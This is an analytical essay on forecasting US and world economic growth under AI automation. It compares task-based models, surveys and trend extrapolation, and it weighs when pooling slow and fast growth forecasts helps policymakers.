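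The model's investment figures are a reason to doubt its dates. The model implies that the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The Stargate data-centre project, one of the largest announced, was worth $500 billion. If investors are assumed to be less certain and less able to profit from research, the ideal investment falls to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. They take it partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it may equally mean that the model overstates the returns.

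Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, instead start from actual investment and work out what it implies. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. They calculate that such spending makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. This figure reflects what investors expect, and they could be wrong too.

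GATE's forecasts are too high in so far as it leaves out the slow spread of technology between firms and treats physical tasks, which need robots, the same as office work. They are too low in so far as it omits all productivity growth unrelated to AI and can't represent AI software that improves itself rapidly without more chips. Listing these omissions is not enough to tell whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall.

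### One formula, very different answers

Mechanistic forecasts can also be slow. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, present three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 without giving any of them a probability. Most of the difference in productivity between the scenarios comes from a simple product:

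productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can do × share of those done with AI × gain per task.

Labour's share is 60%. The table compares this approximation with the results of the full model.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour's tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, as a logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
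| Productivity gain from the formula | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Productivity gain in the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Output, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to the start of 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Each input is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but together they make the productivity gain about 20 times as large. Output rises by more than productivity because the economy also accumulates more capital, 56% more in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors around the world can finance data centres and build them within a year or two, so capital responds more than historical saving rates would suggest. Growth would be slower if investors could not do this.

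Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate uses the same kind of formula. He takes about a fifth of US tasks to be exposed to AI and assumes that firms can profitably automate about a quarter of those within ten years, so AI affects about 5% of all tasks. He calculates a total productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which implies an average saving of about 14% on each affected task.

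Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and estimated a gain of about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. Karger and colleagues report Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. The estimates can differ tenfold without an extreme value for any one input. For example, if 40% of tasks are exposed, half of those are worth automating and the saving is 35%, the gain over the decade is 7%.

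All these inputs are hard to measure, and the formula gives only the size of a one-time gain. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare such a gain to that from the light bulb, which raised growth during its adoption, then left output permanently higher but stopped adding to growth. A forecaster could easily mistake the temporary rise in growth from such a technology for a lasting location shift.

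### The case against double-digit growth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30% or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) quote both and disagree. They consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that they are not making a forecast.

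They do not doubt AI's abilities, which they think are already exploding, and they accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they argue that it would happen only if five assumptions all held:

- Firms automate quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, even as it gets cheaper.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
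- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 60% chance of holding, all five would hold about 8% of the time. But they are positively correlated; for example, firms that automate quickly will also want to invest. Multiplying the probabilities therefore understates the chance that all five hold.

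The last assumption is also probably unnecessary for a year of fast growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% even though faster research has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. However, they assume that AI becomes very capable, and it might need automated research to get there by 2030. They also say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound, because the model omits some feedback between research and automation.

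Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels of output before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year on average, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6%. Because growth would probably rise gradually, growth in the final years would exceed the average. If growth starts at 2% and rises by the same amount each year, doubling in 15 years requires growth of about 7.5% in the final year. A baseline of 4% to 5% therefore allows for a large change in the economy.

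They have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet shows less confidence than their claim about 10%, because they would win it even if growth reached 12%.

### What the data show so far

US labour productivity has grown faster in recent years, but probably not because of AI. According to the CSIS report that Huxiu summarises, it grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. The report attributes the difference to firms that kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later returned to normal staffing. Industries that used more AI did not have significantly faster productivity growth on any of six measures. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, labour productivity rose by 2.5%, but total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment,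 rose by only 0.07%.

Federal Reserve economists reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), using evidence up to about June 2026. They find that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. AI adoption is rising, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. The economists still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

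AI spending already affects output directly, because a new data centre counts as output when a firm builds it, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. The head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said in October 2026 that AI investment was keeping world growth near 3% (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). Such growth is weak evidence for the automation models, since it would also occur if the investment turned out to be a mistake.

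Total US growth has not shown a clear break either. It averaged 2.4% a year between late 2019 and late 2024 and was 2.2% over the following year, according to Bivens in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, forecast growth of 5% for 2027. Chinn (2026) pointed out in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* that, as of August, reported output was still following the average private forecast from April.

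These data rule out very little, because the fast scenarios also imply a small effect by now. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do about 14% of labour's tasks and that people used it for about 10% of those. With a gain per task of 0.30 to 0.45, their formula gives a total productivity gain of only 0.25% to 0.4%. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America estimated AI's current effect at 0.1% and thought it could become ten times larger. In the model, the modest and extreme scenarios diverge nearly entirely after 2027. Until then, slow productivity growth is a good reason to doubt GATE's default forecast, but it is weak evidence about 2030.

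### Which forecasts have the same target

A forecaster can average two forecasts only if they are of the same quantity. Growth of 15.4% in the year to 2030 is not directly comparable with an average of 2.5% over 2025–29, but the scenarios can be converted to five-year averages. Korinek and colleagues set output at the start of 2024 to 100 and give its level at the start of 2030 as 114.5, 122.1 and 149.3. Assuming growth of 2% in 2024, average growth over 2025–29 is about 2.3%, 3.7% and 7.9%. The substantial scenario's 3.7% is fairly close to the 3.3% that economists expect with rapid AI progress, and the conversion removes most of the apparent gap between 15.4% and the survey.

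Estimates of what AI adds to growth also differ in what they measure. Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year is for productivity, while *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts his estimates to 0.12 points a year for output. A forecaster must add either figure to an assumption about growth without AI before comparing it with a growth forecast, and must check that the assumption doesn't already include some effect of AI, as the CBO's baseline now does.

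| Forecast | Target | Horizon | Figure | Method | Can be pooled with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine official and bank baselines | US output growth | Average, 2025–29 | Eight at 1.9–2.1%, OMB 2.8% | Judgement, partly from growth accounting | Economists' 2.5%; converted scenarios |
| Karger and colleagues, economists overall | US output growth | Average, 2025–29 | 2.5% | Survey | Official and bank baselines; converted scenarios |
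| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI progress | US output growth | Average, 2025–29 | 3.3% | Survey, one scenario | None; the overall 2.5% already includes it |
| Korinek and colleagues, converted | US output growth | Average, 2025–29 | 2.3%, 3.7% or 7.9% | Automation model | Baselines and economists' 2.5%, once each scenario has a probability |
| Two official long-run baselines | US output growth | Average, 2045–49 | 1.3% and 1.6% | Judgement and growth accounting | Economists' 2.5% for 2045–49 |
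| Karger and colleagues, economists overall | US output growth | Average, 2045–49 | 2.5% | Survey | Official long-run baselines |
| Acemoglu | Addition to US productivity growth | About ten years | 0.07 points a year | Task formula | Aghion and Bunel |
| Aghion and Bunel | Addition to US productivity growth | About ten years | 0.7 points a year | Task formula | Acemoglu |
| Jones and Tonetti | US output per person, relative to steady growth | 2040 and 2060 | +4% and +19% | Automation model fitted to history | None without conversion |
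| Moll and Imas | Output growth in advanced economies | Next 10–15 years | 4–5% | Judgement based on growth theory | None without a more exact target |
| Potlogea and Ho, GATE default | World output growth | 2027 | 23% | Automation model | None in this table |

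## Whether the insurance argument carries over to AI automation

A forecaster with one growth forecast of 2% and another of 20%, and no way to tell which is right, seems to have the usual reason to pool them. But Hendry and Clements developed their argument for short-range economic forecasts and did not discuss AI. Applying it to automation is an extrapolation from their work, and it needs four premises:

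1. The trend forecast and the mechanistic forecast would miss in opposite directions.
2. At least one of them allows for the break before it happens.
3. The protection is worth having even if the break happens only once.
4. No single model can do the same job as the pool.

### 1. Opposite errors

The table shows the error, in percentage points, that would result from a trend forecast of 2%, a mechanistic forecast of 20% and two pools that combine them.

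| Actual growth | Trend forecast (2%) | Pool with 10% on the mechanistic forecast (3.8%) | Equal-weight pool (11%) | Mechanistic forecast (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | 5 | 6.8 | 14 | 23 |
| 2% | 0 | 1.8 | 9 | 18 |
| 5% | 3 | 1.2 | 6 | 15 |
| 12% | 10 | 8.2 | 1 | 8 |
| 20% | 18 | 16.2 | 9 | 0 |

If growth is 5%, one forecast is too high and the other too low, and the pool with a 10% weight on the mechanistic forecast comes closest. The equal-weight pool's error is twice the trend forecast's, because the mechanistic forecast is much further off. Any positive weight below a third on the mechanistic forecast improves on the trend forecast for this outcome.

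In a slump both forecasts are too high, and any weight on the mechanistic one makes the error larger. The forecaster could widen the range by adding a forecast of slower growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) considers stagnation highly plausible. Output per person has grown steadily for decades while the number of researchers grew exponentially. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and so will output per person.

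Some outcomes lie outside any range of growth forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay at 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. If he is right, a pool that forecast 5% would be accurate until then, and its track record would not reveal the danger.

Combining probability forecasts depends much less on the models making opposite errors. Suppose the trend forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. A slump to −3% growth is then unlikely but not extraordinary, and moving 10% of the weight to a fast-growth model lowers the log score by at most 0.105. With point forecasts, the same shift in weight raises the squared error in the slump from 25 to 46.

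Pairing a trend forecast with a mechanistic one does not ensure opposite errors either, because the result of extrapolating a trend depends on how far back the data go. In Davidson's comparison, output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests 2% in future. World output over the past 10,000 years suggests faster growth, because its growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

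Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to the long record, and when extrapolated, it has output approaching infinity by 2047. The curve's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, more than double the recent rate of about 3%. Davidson built a version that starts from recent growth. This moves the median date for "explosive growth", meaning world output growing by more than 30% a year, from 2043 to 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870.

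So a trend forecast can be as extreme as any automation model. Some mechanistic forecasts, such as Jones and Tonetti's, stay close to the recent trend for decades, so pooling one with a 2% trend forecast would give almost no protection against fast growth. The pool needs both a slow forecast and a fast one, whatever methods produced them.

Even then, the errors may have the same sign if something else changes at the same time. In one of Hendry and Clements' simulations, exports rose along with a third variable that neither model included. The exports model had always overstated the effect of exports, and this happened to make up for most of the missing variable's effect. Its mean squared forecast error (MSFE) was 2.73, compared with 3.68 for the average of the two models. If automation coincided with a fall in energy prices, for example, a model that exaggerated the effect of automation might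 give the best forecast available.

### 2. A forecast that contains the break in advance

If automation transforms growth, it will do so after today's forecasts, so methods that rely only on past data will miss it.

A mechanistic forecast can avoid this, because its author can assume a change that has not yet appeared in the growth figures. Davidson found that most of the models economists use to project world output to 2100 assume technology will keep improving exponentially. He considers them suitable if this century resembles the last, but poorly suited to estimating the chance of a structural break. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the same criticism of extrapolating trends in computing power and AI capabilities, which assumes continuity and so can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

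In the investment and exports example, the exports model helped because exports had shifted before growth responded. AI capabilities and AI investment could give a similar early signal. Forecasters could estimate the exports model's coefficient from data, but nobody has data on an economy in which AI does most of the work, so they have to derive the link between AI and output from theory. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree widely about that link. The mechanistic forecast therefore includes a break in advance, but the actual break may differ from it.

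A forecast that gets the size of a break right but its date wrong can still be useful in a pool. Suppose a mechanistic model predicts that growth will jump from 2% to 20% after five years, but the jump comes after twelve. Over 20 years, a trend forecast that stays at 2% is wrong by 18 points in each of the last eight years, and the mechanistic forecast is wrong by 18 points in each of years six to twelve. An equal-weight pool of the two is wrong by 9 points in all 15 of those years. Its MSFE is 61, compared with 130 for the trend forecast and 113 for the mechanistic one.

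The pool loses this advantage if the model predicts the jump much too early. If the jump came after 17 years, the trend forecast would be wrong in only three years and would have an MSFE of 49, while the pool's would still be 61. Many people who expected fast growth eventually but not soon would therefore have done better to use the trend forecast for the next 20 years.

### 3. Protection against a single break

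Hendry and Clements's case for averaging forecasts relies on repeated episodes, but AI may automate most work only once. There have also been too few earlier breaks in long-run growth to estimate reliable forecast weights. Davidson's figures contain two tenfold increases in the growth rate since 5000 BCE, and he accepts that the early data are so poor that growth may have been roughly constant from then until 1600, which would leave only one increase.

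However, two earlier results hold without repetition. An equal-weight pool's squared error never exceeds the average of its two forecasts' squared errors. A forecast's weight also limits how far the pool's log score can fall below that forecast's own, and this limit applies to the whole path of growth.

An example shows the size of this second benefit. Suppose the trend and fast forecasts are normal distributions centred on 2% and 20% growth, each with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If growth in some year is 20%, the trend forecast alone scores 40.5 points below the fast one, while a pool with a 10% weight on the fast forecast scores only 2.3 points below it. If growth is 2% instead, the pool scores 0.1 points below the trend forecast.

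A household buying insurance is in this position. The insurer relies on having many customers, but the household has only one house and hopes never to claim. The premium is worth paying because it is small compared with the loss it covers.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because an insurer pays out after a loss and a forecast does not. A pool with a better log score just provides a more accurate description of the risk beforehand, which helps only if someone uses it to prepare.

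Automation may also be less of a single event than it seems, because countries and industries will probably automate at different times, and forecasters could learn from those that automate first. But many would use the same AI systems and chips, so a hundred industries would provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

### 4. One model instead of a pool

A growth model that includes "no automation" as a special case might make the pool unnecessary. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to settings of this model that produce 20% growth and a 90% probability to settings that produce 2%. The forecast is identical to a linear pool that gives a 10% weight to a model predicting 20% growth and a 90% weight to one predicting 2%. Mathematically, uncertainty about a parameter within one model is equivalent to uncertainty about which model is right.

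Davidson's own forecast already pools theories in this way. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause such growth at more than a third. Multiplying these gives a chance of explosive growth of more than 10%, and his best estimate was about 30%. If such AI did not arrive, he gave a 2% chance to explosive growth from some other cause. Otherwise he mainly expected growth to slow, because he put about 75% of his weight on theories in which growth depends on the number of researchers.

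These figures are from 2021, and the 30% would probably be higher after the AI progress since then. If it were 80% and the other probability stayed at a third, the product would be 27%.

Economists who build a detailed model of automation tend to vary its parameters, and their results can include almost no slow growth. In the GATE model, for example, Potlogea and Ho found that even much tighter bottlenecks between tasks usually didn't prevent growth from accelerating sharply in the first five years. They left their three growth-slowing changes out of the default version, partly because adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable risks forcing the model to give a desired answer. They also accept that GATE and other existing models are probably misspecified. Varying GATE's parameters accounts for uncertainty about how strong its mechanisms are, but does little to account for the possibility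 that it leaves out something important.

A forecasting tournament provides some evidence of how large that second kind of doubt can be. In 2023, Epoch AI released a model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran this model using the input forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. The table compares the results with the same groups' direct answers.

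| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their inputs, put through the model | 53% | 65% |
| Asked directly | 3.75% | 16% |

If each direct answer were a weighted average of the model's result and some other view, the superforecasters could have given the model a weight of at most 3.75/53, or 7%, and the experts at most 25%. These limits assume that the other view gave transformative AI no chance, so the actual weights would have been lower. Alternatively, the forecasters may never have worked out what their own inputs implied. Either way, a modeller who used only the forecasters' uncertainty about the inputs would have badly misrepresented their beliefs.

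### Which kind of break automation is

Whether to pool information in one model or pool forecasts also depends on the type of break. Hendry and Clements expect pooling information to do better for extraneous breaks, in which an input shifts, but not for breaks in the equation for the outcome. Automation can be either type, depending on how an economist writes the equation.

Davidson describes AI automation both ways. On one description, if AI systems can do any job, they count as additional workers, so total labour is human labour plus AI labour. Output still depends on labour in the same way, but the quantity of labour jumps. This jump is an extraneous break, and the natural response is to build one model that counts AI workers.

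Alternatively, AI is capital that doesn't need a person to use it. Capital then substitutes for labour far more easily than before, which changes the equation itself. An economist can't estimate the new equation from data generated by the old one.

Explosive growth is possible under both descriptions, but they imply different approaches to forecasting. The first is more convincing where an AI system takes over a whole job without other changes. The second seems closer to what happens when firms automate some tasks and reorganise the rest. A forecaster who is unsure which applies has a reason to keep separate models, although neither Davidson nor Hendry and Clements draws this conclusion.

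Hendry and Clements also simulated breaks within the equation. The models had 20 observations, the last five from after the break. The table gives the MSFEs for two kinds of break and two correlations between investment and exports.

| Break in the growth equation | Correlation | Exports model | Investment model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rises by 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
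| Constant rises by 0.8 | −0.75 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Effect of exports doubles | 0.75 | 1.85 | 2.36 | 1.31 |
| Effect of exports doubles | −0.75 | 1.85 | 2.34 | 1.95 |

When the correlation is positive, averaging cancels unrelated errors but doesn't remove the bias caused by the break. After the constant rises, both models' forecasts and their average are about 0.6 too low. To correct this, the pool would need a forecast already based on the new equation.

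The best argument for pooling a mechanistic forecast with a trend forecast is that more data on the past can't show which is right. The mechanistic forecast assumes an equation that nobody has been able to test, and the trend forecast assumes that the old equation will continue to hold.

Combining information also has practical limits. Aiolfi and colleagues, in *Forecast combinations*, point out that survey forecasts can only be pooled as forecasts, because nobody has access to everything each forecaster knew. The same is true of official growth forecasts that rely on judgement. In their tests, a single regression that combined the survey average with past data and common economic factors did worse than a simple average of separate forecasts in 46 of 56 cases. The regression had to estimate many coefficients from a short sample, and a model of automation has even less relevant data.

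### How much weight to give each forecast

Together, the premises support giving both forecasts some weight, but they don't determine how much. A weight of 1% on the 20% growth forecast gives an average of 2.2%, and a weight of 50% gives 11%. With log scores, the best weight for a forecast is the probability that it is right, so the forecaster still has to judge how likely AI is to transform growth.

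Davidson makes the most explicit case for mixing forecasts. Before considering theory, he puts some weight on both the steady trend and the accelerating one. He favours the steady trend for the near future, because its data are more recent and reliable, and gives the accelerating one more weight over longer periods. For example, if 20% growth has a weight of 5% for next year and 30% for 2060, and the remaining weight is on 2% growth, the average forecast rises from 2.9% to 7.4%. He also argues, in what he calls an "ignorance story", that growth has risen greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands, so nobody should rule out another rise. This is a good reason to give the accelerating trend some weight, but it does not help to choose between a weight of 5% and one of 50%.

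Potlogea and Ho also recommend moderate confidence. Their examples of extreme views are probabilities below 1% or above 99% that growth above 30% a year is possible this century. Almost everyone could avoid those extremes and still disagree about policy.

Holden Karnofsky made a more general case in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He was writing about choosing charities, but he later prompted Davidson's study of growth. Sequence thinking means reaching a conclusion through one chain of assumptions, as in an automation model. Cluster thinking means considering several separate views and limiting the influence of the uncertain ones, however dramatic their conclusions.

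His main reason is that one mistake can ruin the whole calculation. In his example, an argument has ten steps, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives between 0.1% and 11%. If one step's true probability were 1 in 100,000, or if the argument omitted an unlikely condition, the result would be completely wrong. A growth forecast that relies on fast automation, cheap robots and willing investors has the same weakness.

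But a forecast with a small weight can still have a large influence on an average if it is extreme enough. If a forecast has a weight of 10%, replacing its prediction of 10% growth with 30% raises the pool's forecast from 2.8% to 4.8%. An ordinary weighted average therefore doesn't do what Karnofsky wants, which is to limit an uncertain argument's effect on the decision, whatever number the argument produces.

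Karnofsky also sees advantages in a single chain of reasoning. It makes assumptions easier to check, and it can lead to the deep understanding people need to predict well in radically unfamiliar situations. An economy run largely by AI would be such a situation. GiveWell's essay therefore gives some support to each side, and Karnofsky uses chains of reasoning to investigate a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

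People who forecast AI progress mix methods in a similar way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) explains that its modellers base their overall views partly on their model and partly on intuition. They also think quantitative trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. *My AI Opinions* keeps some probability on dates after 2045, partly to allow for being fundamentally wrong and partly out of respect for those who expect AI to develop like a normal technology. These are forecasts of AI rather than growth, but they also avoid relying on one model.

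Others doubt that an unexplained trend deserves any weight. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that a chart of rising AI revenue can't show whether the rise will continue, because that depends on the technology. The same objection applies to extrapolating from 150 years of 2% growth. Davidson found no convincing theoretical reason why growth should stay exponential, so most of the evidence that it will is the trend's long record. That record still deserves considerable weight in forecasts for the next few years.

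### Removing extreme forecasts

Forecasters who pool many forecasts often discard the most extreme ones. Hendry and Clements suggest that a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts, or perhaps a median might be necessary to stop one very poor forecast from needlessly worsening the pool. Aiolfi and colleagues applied an "insanity filter" to their non-linear models, replacing any forecast more than six interquartile ranges from the median with the latest observed value. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of a set of numbers.

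These precautions suit models that occasionally produce wild forecasts, and the filter changed fewer than 1% of the forecasts. A similar rule applied to growth forecasts from different sources could remove the protection. Of nine official and bank forecasts for US growth in 2025–29, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1% and one was 2.8%. If Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, which averages 3.7%, is added, the middle half of the ten lies between 1.9% and 2.1%, so the rule would remove anything above about 3.3%. That would exclude the substantial scenario, as well as their extreme scenario of 7.9%.

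A forecast that differs greatly from the others is more likely to be a mistake if differences that large rarely occur in reality. GiveWell's essay gives the example of a component that differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, probably because of a coding error. A growth forecast ten times as high as the others is less clearly absurd, because world growth has risen about tenfold before.

A survey can have the same effect as trimming if it doesn't ask about unlikely outcomes. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. The survey didn't let them comment on anything they considered less than 10% likely. Someone who fitted normal distributions to their answers would conclude that they gave explosive growth almost no chance, even though they were never asked about it.

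Trimming within groups keeps most of the benefit without this problem. Suppose the mechanistic forecasts are 5%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 300%, the last because of a mistake in the units. Their median is 12%. If the trend forecasts have a median of 2% and the mechanistic group gets a weight of 10%, the pool's forecast is 3%, which still reflects the possibility of fast growth but doesn't depend on the size of the mistake. The forecaster must still decide which models belong in each group, and someone who dislikes forecasts of fast growth could exclude them then.

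### Averages that describe no likely future

Over ten years, growth of 2% a year multiplies output by 1.22, and growth of 20% a year multiplies it by 6.19. Averaging the two growth rates gives quite a different forecast from averaging the two levels of output.

| Weight on 20% growth | Average growth rate | Output after ten years at that rate | Average of the two output levels |
|---|---|---|---|
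| 10% | 3.8% | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 11% | 2.84 | 3.71 |

The average level is higher because growth compounds, so the fast case adds more to output than the slow case takes away. With equal weights, reaching the average level of 3.71 would require growth of about 14% a year, not 11%. Neither method is wrong, but a forecaster who publishes an average should state whether it is an average of growth rates or of output levels.

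If only the two original growth rates are possible, output will not end up near 2.84 or 3.71 times its starting level. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) criticises mixing for a related reason. It argues that forecasters disagree about mechanisms, such as whether AI can do hard tasks and whether it can automate research, so governments should neither split the difference between the extreme forecasts nor commit to one side. Rather than delay until the dispute is settled, they should monitor which mechanisms are operating and adapt.

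An average is still the right number for some purposes. If tax revenue is a fixed share of output, a finance ministry that wants its expected revenue in ten years needs the average level of output. With a 10% chance of fast growth, expected revenue is 1.72 times today's. Using the average growth rate instead would give 1.45, which is too low.

For borrowing, the same average could be dangerous. Suppose a government owes one year's output and plans to double its debt over ten years. Dividing the new debt by the expected level of output gives a debt of 117% of output. But there is a 90% chance that growth will be 2% a year, which would leave the debt at 164%. In the fast case it would be 32%. AI Frontiers warns of governments borrowing against an AI boom that never comes. A finance ministry needs to see all the possible outcomes and decide whether it could cope with the bad one.

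Deciding whether to prepare for mass unemployment requires the probability that AI will displace many workers, not average growth. If better retraining and unemployment systems would cost $10 billion and prevent $200 billion of harm in that event, they are worth building when its probability is above 5%. A forecaster who reports only average growth of 3.8% leaves out this probability, and giving fast automation no weight amounts to deciding against preparing.

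Monitoring can improve these probabilities. AI Frontiers recommends tracking wages by occupation, the depth of AI adoption in regulated industries and the productivity of research. Suppose one of these indicators changes in a way that is four times as likely if AI is about to transform growth than if it isn't. A forecaster who started with a probability of 10% should then raise it to 31%, and a second, independent signal of the same strength would raise it to 64%. A forecaster who started at zero would stay there, so monitoring is better seen as a way to update the weights than as a substitute for them.

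It is unclear how early such signals would come. Davidson describes seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus ran on US data for signs of approaching explosive growth. Five found none, and the other two suggested that it might arrive around 2100. The data ended in about 2014, and Davidson was unsure how much warning such tests would give. In May 2026, according to AI Frontiers, AI use was still below 10% in most industries and wage gaps between occupations were not narrowing. AI Frontiers treated this as evidence for the sceptics, but acknowledged that people who predict explosive growth were not making predictions about 2026.

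A government can revise its budget every year as the evidence changes, so it can start with a small weight on fast growth without much danger. It has less room to correct a pension promise that lasts 40 years. Linking the payments to actual growth can reduce the risk by making them depend less on forecasts. Where that is impossible, officials have to choose weights before the indicators are useful.
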